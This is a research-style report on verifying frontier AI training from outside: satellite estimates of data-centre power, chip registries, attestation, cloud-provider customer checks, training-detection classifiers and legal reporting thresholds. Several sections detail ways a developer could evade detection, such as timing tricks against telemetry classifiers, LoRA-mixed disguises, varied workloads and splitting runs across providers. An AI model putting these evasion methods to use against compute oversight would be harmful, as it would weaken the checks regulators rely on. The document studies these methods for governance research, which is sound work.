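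Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. Epoch AI's results rebut the claim about power fairly well, at least for sites with visible cooling. Heim and Pilz are still right about the number and type of chips. That information comes from purchase records and company statements, and satellite images only give an upper limit on how many chips could be running.

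Several sources together give a better estimate than any one of them. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six, including the substations, the cooling and the gas turbines. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

When Epoch AI published *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* in November 2025, its database covered 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI compute. By December 2026 it covered 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the AI compute in operation, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. The database omits most sites that opened before 2024, and its coverage is less complete outside the United States. Epoch AI also warns that many sites under 100 megawatts may be missing. The reference run needs only 67 megawatts on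 GB200s with 8-bit arithmetic. A developer may therefore have a suitable site that is not in the database.

### Project Rainier's campus in Indiana

Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, shows how the evidence fits together over time. Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, but the buildings and permits would look the same if Amazon were training its own models there. The table follows the chronology in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

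| Date | Evidence | Buildings counted as running | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Seven roofs finished for over five months | 7 | 398 MW | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | Four more roofs finished for over seven months; generators look complete | 11 | 626 MW | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | Five more buildings have had as long as earlier ones needed | 16 | 910 MW | 686,000 |
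| October 2026 | Two more reach their expected opening date | 18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |

The cooling method doesn't work here because these buildings, like many Amazon data centres, draw in outside air and have no obvious fans to count. Epoch AI used air permits and generators instead, and got about 57 megawatts for each of the first 16 buildings.

Epoch AI puts a Trainium2 chip at about 871 watts, including its share of the servers and networking, and at 0.66 of an H100. For the first seven buildings, this gives:

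398 MW ÷ 871 W ≈ 457,000 chips

457,000 × 0.66 ≈ 300,000 H100-equivalents

In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said in an interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were already running in Indiana. That is within 10% of the calculated figure, and it is the best check on the whole chronology. The same calculation gives roughly 700,000 chips for December.

The later dates rest on less evidence. Epoch AI generally assumes that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is finished, or later if the power or cooling equipment isn't in place. Its most recent photograph of New Carlisle, from 3 June 2026, shows equipment still under construction around the last two buildings. The October figure is therefore a forecast, and although its date has passed, nobody has photographed the result. Epoch AI also seems to assume that those two buildings use newer chips than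 Trainium2, because its estimate of the computing they add per megawatt is higher than Trainium2 can deliver. However, its description of the site mentions only Trainium2.

Analysts working from similar evidence can disagree about timing. *Data Centers 2026*, a survey of the largest campuses, found that Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first site to reach 1 gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

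Project names can also mislead, because one name may cover several sites. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that Claude was running on 1 million Trainium2 chips, less than two weeks after Amazon's cloud chief had spoken of 500,000. But Albergotti's figure was for all of Project Rainier, which covers three states. An investigator who assigned the million chips to Indiana would have doubled their estimate of the campus's size. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Mississippi site held another 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 300,000 chips if they were all Trainium2. Added to Indiana's 700,000, that makes a million, though Epoch AI is less sure that Anthropic is the only user of the Mississippi site.

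### Where the outside evidence stops

Google's Omaha site is almost exactly the same size as the reference run's cluster. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts it at 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, it could complete the reference run in about 74 days with 16-bit arithmetic, or in half that time with 8-bit. Epoch AI is confident that Google owns the chips, but it lists Google DeepMind as their user with the label "speculative".

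During those 74 days, nothing visible from outside would have to change. Once a data centre is built, satellite images show little more than cars coming and going. Drones with thermal cameras can confirm that the equipment is running, but they can't distinguish training from other computing. Google has records of which jobs ran on which chips, but it has no customer to bill for those jobs and no landlord who needs a copy of the records, so no outside party keeps a record of the workload.

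Electricity readings add only limited evidence that a data centre is training AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and notes that large training runs draw high, sustained power. Climate simulations and other heavy computing can too, and Ansari found no published study of how often such readings would lead someone to mistake other work for AI training.

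A run that fills only part of a site would be harder still to pick out. Epoch AI puts Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at 676 megawatts and 770,000 H100-equivalents. The reference run would occupy 21% of it for 90 days and draw at most about 143 megawatts. Data centres typically average 60–80% of their power capacity, a range of 135 megawatts at Prometheus, so someone reading the meter might mistake the run for an ordinary busy quarter. Meta's recommender systems also run on AI chips, so they could just as well account for the extra power.

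Public evidence can't always establish that a data centre is for AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) used a machine-learning model to look for AI data centres by their published characteristics. The model was trained on sites with clear evidence of AI chips or AI work, with the rest treated as unknown rather than as non-AI. It found more sites with evidence of AI than random selection would, but the study presents its selections as leads to follow up. The study also counts buildings that do other computing alongside AI as AI sites.

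### The chance of finding a secret site

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer does not try to hide. Estimates of what would happen if it tried come mostly from research on international agreements, where each side worries that the other has an undeclared data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that investigators could find most unconcealed sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) or more. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more candidates to check. The threshold is based on one test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think an owner could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect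 this to be difficult near the upper end of that range.

The reference run falls inside that range. Over nine months, which is about the longest a run can sensibly last, it needs 54,000 H100s with 16-bit arithmetic or 27,000 with 8-bit. An investigator could therefore expect to find an unconcealed site big enough for the run but couldn't rule out a hidden one. Because the 10-megawatt threshold measures power, more computing fits below it with each generation of chips. On Rubin chips, the nine-month run would need between 8 and 33 megawatts, so it could already fall below the threshold.

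Sales records limit how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had traced to a named company, out of 20.2 million produced. They think researchers could also trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million with no known owner.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Its *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips under a joint agreement. Most chips are in data centres too big to hide, and the two governments would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten used only public information, so much of the difference between their million missing chips and Plan A's 1.5% comes from assuming that manufacturers would share those records.

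How much the missing 1.5% matters depends on whose chips they are. It would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents if taken from the world's stock at the end of 2025, enough to complete the reference run in seven weeks. The same share of the 1.1 million attributed to China would be about 17,000, which would need well over two years. The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert programme using such a remainder would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, though *Additional research for Plan A* reports substantial uncertainty and differing intuitions within the team about covert projects. Rodriguez and Cox similarly write that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, but they are summarising the same plan, so this isn't independent support.

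### Evidence from inside the site

The quickest way to learn about a workload is from the staff, who know what the machines are doing. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four ways of checking on developers: legal protection for whistleblowers, audits, software records and hardware checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates whistleblowers, interviews and other human sources as highly feasible in under a year. However, investigators can't control when someone will leak information, and one employee may know about only one project.

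**Inspection** needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart describe how international inspectors would visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest borrowing two practices from nuclear inspectors: using cameras that reveal tampering, and checking the building against its design to rule out undeclared rooms. The obstacle is access, since an owner has little reason to admit inspectors unless a law or treaty requires it. Inspections also take a lot of labour. Inspectors can count chips and trace cables, but they can't see whether the chips are training a language model or ranking advertisements. To find out, they would need the operator's records and some way to test them.

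A **chip registry** would give every advanced chip an identity and record each change of owner and location. Seven of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. Ansari considers it feasible in the near term because fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. The closest equivalent in 2026 is manufacturers' sales records, which outsiders see only in part. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US export control agency to continue tracking where American chips are sold. A registry that began now would miss the millions of chips already installed. Proposals usually address this by requiring owners to declare them on joining an agreement, but this works only as well as the search for undeclared sites. For a developer like Google, a registry would confirm which chips it owns and where they are, which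 outsiders can already estimate, but would not record how the chips are used.

**Location checks** can help keep such a registry accurate. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers in different places can narrow the area down. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has security features that could support the method, but strong protection against physical tampering would need more research.

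The US government has used a cruder method. BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*, which retells a Reuters report, describes tracking devices hidden in some shipments of AI servers. Buyers in China expected the devices and looked for them. Trackers and timing checks both help to catch chips that leave where they should be, but neither would reveal it if Google trained a model in Omaha on chips registered there.

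**Attestation** comes closer to showing what a chip is running. A chip that supports it uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a report on the software it has loaded, and a remote computer can verify that report. The H100 can do this because cloud customers want proof that nobody has interfered with their machines. Ansari warns that existing systems did not cover jobs spread over many chips, such as frontier training, though Nvidia had suggested adding support for them. The H100 also counts its own operations, but engineers designed those counters to find faults, and an owner who controls the chip's firmware might be able to alter them.

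Researchers have proposed tamper-resistant meters for future chips. One design scatters 10,000 security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up under 1% of an H100. Some designs would also let a regulator shut the chip down remotely. Many governments would refuse this because it would give foreigners power over their computing, but an investigator needs only the meter, so a design could leave out remote shutdown. The larger problem is time. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began in 2026, the meters would become widespread between about 2031 and 2034.

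### Checking the work without trusting the chips

Because of that delay, some researchers want to put the measuring equipment outside the chips, where it could work at existing sites. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one such design. Devices called taps would record traffic on the network cables, and the operator would be committed to those records before knowing which parts inspectors would check. Inspectors would then choose samples at random and rerun the corresponding calculations on separate machines. If the operator had declared a recommender system but trained a language model, the results should differ from those on record.

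The cost of network taps depends on where they are installed. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price. Taps on the much faster links inside would cost about 0.2–1.5%, and would probably sample the traffic instead of recording all of it. For New Carlisle, which Epoch AI values at $39.3 billion, that means under $4 million at the boundary and $79–590 million inside. The boundary taps would miss most of a training run, because its chips mainly exchange data with one another. The internal taps are affordable for a site of this scale, but too expensive for a developer to install out of goodwill.

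Secrecy is harder to deal with than cost. The records needed to check a training run could expose the model, its training data and the methods behind it, and a foreign inspector might also learn how to attack the site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) treats this trade-off between transparency and security as one of the main challenges. The *System overview* design reduces what inspectors learn by having the evidence examined on machines with no outside connection and restricting what information can leave them. The design needs no chips that both sides trust, but one side must still rely on certain parts, such as those that control what information gets out, so the design keeps these small and simple.

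Harack and colleagues also point out that proving a negative is harder than proving a positive. Google could show that one declared job was what it claimed, but to show that it had run no secret training, it would have to account for all its chips, all the time. Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback for chips that inspectors can't check is to switch them off and verify that they stay off. This would rule out secret training on those chips, but it would idle hardware worth billions of dollars.

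None of these systems was monitoring a frontier developer's own data centres in 2026. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the necessary technology is one to two years away. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes tools being built to check, for example, that training uses the agreed code and data, or that the model in use is one that has passed certain tests. Amodo is still asking companies and governments which of these claims they most want to verify, because some of the tools can check only one claim.

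## Observing a developer that rents: what the cloud provider can see

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider already holds records that an inspector would have to demand from a developer that owns its chips, such as Google. An investigator can usually use those records to establish who rented the chips, how many and for how long, but it is harder to tell what the customer did with the chips.

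### What a provider records

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) examined what data cloud providers collect, using six providers' privacy policies and six interviews with providers. The table summarizes their findings.

| Information | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
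| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster data | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Only by changing how the work runs, probably making it slower |
| Server data | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | As for cluster data |
| The work itself | Code, training data, model settings | No | Does not apply |

Billing data is the most useful to an investigator because it shows how many chips a customer has ordered, which limits what the customer can train, even if the account is under a false name. The provider also knows which building the chips are in and how it has wired them together, so it can tell whether 20,000 servers could work on a single job or only on many small ones.

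A cloud provider normally doesn't know a customer's code, data, model or purpose. According to Heim and colleagues, providers look at customers' data only with permission, to keep a cluster working, or when the law compels them. Providers can ask what the chips are for, but have few ways to check the answer.

How much information a provider can collect also depends on the service it sells. In a managed service, the customer submits a job, such as adapting an existing model to examples the customer uploads, and the provider's software starts it. The provider therefore knows that the job is training, which model it involves and when it finishes. Frontier developers are unlikely to train their main models this way because they want more control over the hardware.

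Virtual machines give the customer more privacy. A program called a hypervisor divides a physical server into what look like separate computers, and the customer installs its own software on them. The provider controls the hypervisor and can use it to measure how busy the machines are, but it doesn't normally look at the programs running on them.

A customer that leases a whole building may run the servers directly, without the provider's hypervisor. The provider then loses some readings from inside the servers, though it can still measure their power use and the traffic between them. But every reading for the building now covers only that customer. At Colossus 1, where Anthropic leases all the capacity, the main electricity meter measures Anthropic's use alone, whereas the meter at a shared site combines the use of many customers.

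### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues want governments to use the provider's position, much as governments require airlines to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people. They propose four roles for the provider: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a **securer**, the provider protects its customers' models and data from theft. Large providers guard their buildings and networks well enough to stop opportunistic thieves, but probably not hackers working for a government. This role reveals little about who is training what.

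As a **record keeper**, the cloud provider retains information about customers and their usage so that the authorities can obtain it later, for instance to find out who trained a system that has caused harm. Providers already keep most of these records for their own business. A provider might hand them over only in response to a warrant instead of reporting them routinely.

A provider acting as a **verifier** checks what customers tell it. Heim and colleagues judge that a provider could probably confirm a customer's identity, recognise large-scale training and estimate the compute used. It couldn't confirm which data went into a model without seeing the customer's code and data.

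An **enforcer** limits or cuts off a customer's access. The provider can easily do this for an entire account because it controls the machines. To block one particular model without affecting the customer's other work, the provider would need to know which model is running.

The same duties would apply to companies that use their own chips, so Google couldn't avoid them by calling DeepMind an internal user. But these companies would be keeping records on themselves.

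### The know-your-customer proposal

Egan and Heim (2023) describe the identity check in detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They base it on the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks use against money laundering.

The scheme sets a compute threshold so that providers can leave small customers alone. Egan and Heim suggest starting at the compute used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, and reviewing the threshold regularly. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours into FLOP and keeps a running total, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Few customers should fall near the threshold, because most use either far less or far more compute than a frontier developer.

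Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider checks the customer's identity. It asks for proof of incorporation, a registered address and the names of directors. It also identifies the beneficial owners, meaning the people who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25% of it. The provider checks the answers against government registries. It also asks what the compute is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it.

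The provider then keeps a record of the large customers it has accepted or refused, and watches for usage that doesn't fit the stated purpose. It reports to the government any customer that matches an official description of high risk. Warning signs include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and an order for much more compute than the leading models need.

The provider can respond by suspending the customer's access, and should also do so if a customer reaches the threshold without having passed the check. Regulators would penalise providers that ignored the rules. Egan and Heim cite banking as a warning. American banks largely disregarded their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

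Such a scheme probably wouldn't produce a public list of frontier developers. A well-known American laboratory would pass the check, and unless it matched a high-risk description, its details would stay in the provider's files.

The US government took up part of the idea almost at once. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for providers to identify foreign customers and report those that trained models with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Commerce proposed detailed rules in early 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026, before the November 2026 US rule on customers who rent across borders, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that American cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers or tell the government about them. CNAS thought providers probably collected some information anyway, especially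 from their largest customers, but considered this no substitute for a structured system.

### The reference run as a bill

In a provider's accounts, the reference run would appear as 163,000 H100s reserved for 90 days, or 351 million chip-hours, at a price of roughly $0.7–1 billion. To find the largest training run this could represent, the provider assumes that every chip worked at its peak speed for every hour:

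351 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second ≈ 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP

An estimate based only on the bill and the chip's published speed is 2.5 times the true figure of 5 × 10^26, because the chips achieved only 40% of their peak. The provider can report this estimate without reading any customer data, and can make a closer one if it measures how busy the chips are.

If the provider doesn't know whether the customer used 16-bit or the faster 8-bit arithmetic, the safe upper limit doubles to 2.5 × 10^27 operations. The provider also has to account for the type of chip. If the customer used GB200s with 16-bit arithmetic, the bill would list only 138 million chip-hours, but the upper limit would still be about 1.25 × 10^27 operations.

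Anyone setting a threshold should also check published examples against the formula. Heim and colleagues state that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but the formula gives about 38,000. A provider that looked only at customers with 60,000 or more H100s could therefore miss some capable of such a run.

With the 16-bit limit, the reference run's account would pass 10^26 on the eighth day. Egan and Heim's warnings would come on the fourth and sixth days. The warnings alone would leave little time to investigate a company's owners, but in practice the provider would have much longer, because a customer has to negotiate an order this large in advance.

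The upper limit is most useful for ruling customers out. A company that has rented 5,000 H100s for 90 days can't have used more than 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP on them, even with 8-bit arithmetic, so it can't have passed 10^26 FLOP on those chips. For the largest customers, the limit is far too loose to be useful. If OpenAI had rented all the compute it had at the end of 2025 from one provider, the limit calculated from 90 days of bills would have been 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic, or 27 times the reference run.

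Most of that compute would have gone into work other than the training run. Egan and Heim suggest that a developer's total use may be two to four times what the training run takes, because of experiments and revisions. Denain and Wu's later estimate for OpenAI implies about ten times, excluding the chips used to answer users' requests.

### Telling training from other work

Workload classification is meant to distinguish these uses by their outward signs. Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to involve tens of thousands of chips that run steadily, exchange data in regular patterns and have little internet traffic. A cluster answering users' requests should have more internet traffic and less regular activity.

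*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a simpler rule. The provider checks three measures: the total number of operations a job could perform, the number it could perform per second, and the speed of the links between servers. The provider classifies a job as training if it exceeds the thresholds for all three, and as possible training if it exceeds only one or two. A customer can disguise a job by adding fake activity, but can't reduce the amount of computing that training needs.

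This rule would catch the reference run, but it would also flag many other jobs. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 total operations, which a customer renting H100s could reach with 281,000 chip-hours, for less than $1 million. A large cluster running a finished model would probably exceed all three thresholds and count as training. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous run, and expect inspectors to resolve the doubtful cases.

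In 2026, researchers published three tests of methods that better distinguish training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips can supply every second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of chip, with at most eight chips per machine. A program that learned from these runs classified 98.2% of cases correctly and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

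Even at that error rate, most of a busy provider's alarms could be false. If it tested 1,000 ordinary jobs and ten training runs, it would probably catch all ten runs but also flag about 31 ordinary jobs, so about three out of four alarms would be false.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. In the last round, they designed the disguises around how the classifier worked. It examined the readings in windows of at least five seconds, so one trick was to run four seconds of training across the boundary between two windows, taking up less than half of each. Such tricks escaped the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After it was retrained on some of them, it caught 43–87% of the cases that used a trick not in its training data. It did much better when the training ran on several chips at once, catching at least 99.6% of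 disguised cases. That is encouraging for detecting frontier training, though the test used only eight chips, far fewer than 163,000.

Reading a chip's built-in counters suits a cloud provider because an ordinary customer can't alter the readings, though a tenant that runs the servers itself might be able to forge them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements that could indicate how busy a chip is without using those counters.

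Another way to avoid relying on readings that could be forged is to use a sensor outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples of undisguised workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen.

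The researchers also tested four ways of disguising training. For each disguise, they used a classifier that had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the disguises. The fourth mixed ordinary inference with LoRA, a technique that adapts an existing model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Detection fell to 48–88% for this disguise, though an extra rule raised it to at least 98%. This weakness matters less for someone looking for a new frontier model, because LoRA adapts an existing one. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%. The study covered only one chip, and a provider would need to fit probes throughout a data centre to use the method widely.

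Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single power meter for a whole site could be enough to detect training. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The speed of this cycle drifts, so they used a sonar method for tracking a drifting signal. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

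Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but a full day of meter readings was still enough to detect at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93–267%. If the same penalty applied to the reference run, the developer would need about 315,000 to 600,000 H100s instead of 163,000, at a much higher cost.

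These results apply better to a leased building than to a shared one, because the simulated training run accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. A run that took up a fifth of a large site would be harder to detect. Other work with a similar rhythm can also cause false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, so their error rates have yet to be confirmed in one.

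### Runs split across providers

A developer can try to stay below every provider's threshold by splitting up its training run, as some bank customers split up large deposits to avoid a report. Researchers call this compute structuring. The developer can train on one provider's chips for a while and then move the partly trained model to another provider, or it can use several providers at once.

Splitting the reference run into successive pieces would be awkward for the developer. If providers counted chip-hours at 16-bit peak speed, the developer would need 13 pieces to keep each below 10^26 operations. It would have to rent 163,000 H100s for about a week for each piece, in a market built on multi-year contracts. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. If they are right, at least one provider would receive a second order from the same customer. Their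 assumption about the number of providers will become less safe as chips improve and neoclouds grow.

A threshold for computing speed makes this kind of splitting harder still. The reference run's cluster has a peak of 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second, which a provider can calculate on the first day, however short the contract. Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^20 for the owners of clusters. But a developer that stretched the run to nine months could use a cluster with a peak of only about half that threshold. Seferis and Fist therefore want a limit so low that a frontier model trained below it would take three years or more, by which time it would be out of date. For the reference run, that limit would be about 13,000 H100s.

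The developer could still rent 13 clusters of about 12,500 H100s at the same time. To catch this, Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using coded customer identities. The body would add up any jobs that belonged to the same customer and exchanged a lot of data. After every step of ordinary training, each cluster would have to send an amount of data comparable in size to the whole model.

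Low-communication training weakens this test. The groups of chips that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024 synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Sending a trillion-parameter model that often would average about 7 gigabits per second. A large company might move that much data between clouds for innocent reasons, and compression could reduce the training traffic. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adds that a developer could vary the intervals to hide the pattern, and that detection would be difficult unless providers shared information.

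Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method fails if the clusters can train with almost no communication. They reply that nobody had shown this to work at the frontier, and that even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave a noticeable amount. Their argument rests on assumptions about what providers can measure, and they did not test it on a real cloud. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) is more pessimistic about monitoring internet traffic, which it considers too easy for a determined developer to evade, and favours tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers. Ansari reports that Mueller is even more sceptical, arguing that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all such computing.

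Matching customers' identities looks more promising than matching their traffic, because it works even if the clusters never communicate. One obstacle is that competing companies that exchange information about customers may break American antitrust law. Egan and Heim point out that US authorities have accepted similar exchanges about cybersecurity threats, and suggest a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

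### Resellers and front companies

Matching customer identities fails if each cluster is rented under a different company's name. A provider may also be renting to a reseller, as CoreWeave does with Microsoft, and online chip marketplaces can add more intermediaries. Questions about who ultimately uses the chips have also arisen over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

The KYC proposal would deal with this by making providers ask about subletting and beneficial owners. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to disclose their owners, due to start in January 2024, would make front companies easier to expose. But the Treasury exempted American companies from that rule in March 2025, so providers can't rely on it for domestic customers.

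Cloud providers can examine unusual customers closely, because few companies order enough compute to train a frontier model. Heim and colleagues recommend borrowing the stricter checks that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report. A new company with no products and no obvious source of money would have trouble explaining an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An established reseller would attract less suspicion, so the provider would need a contract requiring the reseller to identify its customers.

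### When a threshold falls behind

A fixed threshold becomes less meaningful over time because developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after about 18 months, training a model as capable as the one from the reference run would take less than 10^26 FLOP.

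Egan and Heim propose lowering the threshold regularly as a remedy, but each reduction means it covers more customers, many of whom will be nowhere near the frontier.

A single total also doesn't show how much the training improved the model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which far outperformed GPT-4o on difficult science and mathematics questions after a small amount of additional training in reasoning. Spending the same compute on more of GPT-4o's original training would have made almost no difference. A customer that starts with a strong model could therefore make it much more capable by renting a modest amount of compute.

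Heim and colleagues suggest using other signs of risk alongside compute, such as the type of training data and the design of the model. A provider normally can't see these, so the developer would have to supply the information.

### Confidentiality

Cloud customers pay for privacy as well as chips, and some providers offer confidential computing, in which the hardware prevents even the provider from reading the customer's code and data. The provider can still use the bill to calculate the upper limit on training compute.

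The same technology might eventually let a customer prove one fact about its work, such as that it had not used a certain dataset, and keep everything else secret. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use when they wrote.

Measurements of power and traffic can expose confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to reconstruct parts of a model and users' text. A probe that takes ten million readings a second therefore puts trade secrets at greater risk than a record of chip-hours does. A provider could limit the intrusion by starting with the bill and taking finer measurements only when a very large customer's account of its work doesn't match it.

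### Providers with a stake in their customers

All these proposals depend on the provider being willing to report what it finds. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google and SpaceX compete with it. An investor would lose money if a regulator stopped its customer's training run. A competitor might welcome the delay, or use what it learns about a rival's plans. SpaceX has reasons both to report and to stay silent, since Anthropic is its rival and its customer.

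Egan and Heim would rely on penalties for providers, rewards for employees who report violations, and government spot checks. Heim and colleagues want standard reporting rules for all providers, which would give each company less discretion over what to disclose about a partner or rival.

A regulator could also compare a provider's reports with chipmakers' sales records and the electricity supplied to the provider's sites. If the provider left out the customer behind the reference run, it would have to find another way to explain the chips and power that customer used.

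## Which reports the law requires, and from whom

A regulator can compare a cloud provider's records with a developer's own account only if the law requires someone to hand them over. That duty can fall on the developer, the cluster's owner, or the compute provider that rents out the chips. As of December 2026, nearly all the duties in force fall on the developer. The United States planned to make cluster owners report as well, but dropped the plan in January 2025.

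A reporting duty on developers applies whoever owns the chips, so it covers both owned and rented compute. It covers pooled compute only if the law can treat somebody as the developer. A duty on owners covers any large site, including one that a provider rents out, but it identifies the owner rather than the customer renting the compute. A duty on providers covers only rented compute. The recent American rule of this kind, from November 2026, concerns customers who rent across borders.

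| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | Arrangements covered | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, training runs | Developer | 10^26 operations | Owned and rented | Ended January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | Owner | 10^20 operations per second | Owned; rented, without the tenant's name | Ended January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Developer | 10^25 FLOP | Owned and rented; pooled if somebody markets the model | In force |
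| California SB 53 | Developer | 10^26 operations | Owned and rented; pooled unclear | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | 10^26 operations | Owned and rented; pooled if a group acts together | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Chinese filing rules | Company offering a public service | Public launch | Any, but only after launch | In force |

### The thresholds in machines

The formula used for the reference run converts each legal threshold into a number of chips. The figures below assume H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, rented at $2 an hour.

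| Training compute | H100s | Power for the chips and servers | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 33 | 47 kW | $140,000 |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 4.7 MW | $14 million |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 47 MW | $140 million |
| Reference run, 5 × 10^26 | 163,000 | 236 MW | $700 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to find most unconcealed sites at 10 megawatts. A training run at the European threshold needs less than half that, so an outsider would probably miss it without a legal duty to report or a leak. A run at the American threshold is easier to find if it uses H100s, but on GB200s with 8-bit arithmetic it needs only about 6,400 chips and 13 megawatts.

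The cluster threshold measures speed instead of total work. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit peak, and these draw 147 megawatts. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days and finish the reference run in 145, so a developer willing to take longer could stay below the threshold with a smaller cluster.

### Executive Order 14110 and the owners of clusters

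President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It required the Department of Commerce to collect reports from developers on their current and planned training, on who held the finished model's parameters, and on the results of safety tests. Until the department set its own criteria, this applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. About 33 H100s can perform 10^23 operations in three months.

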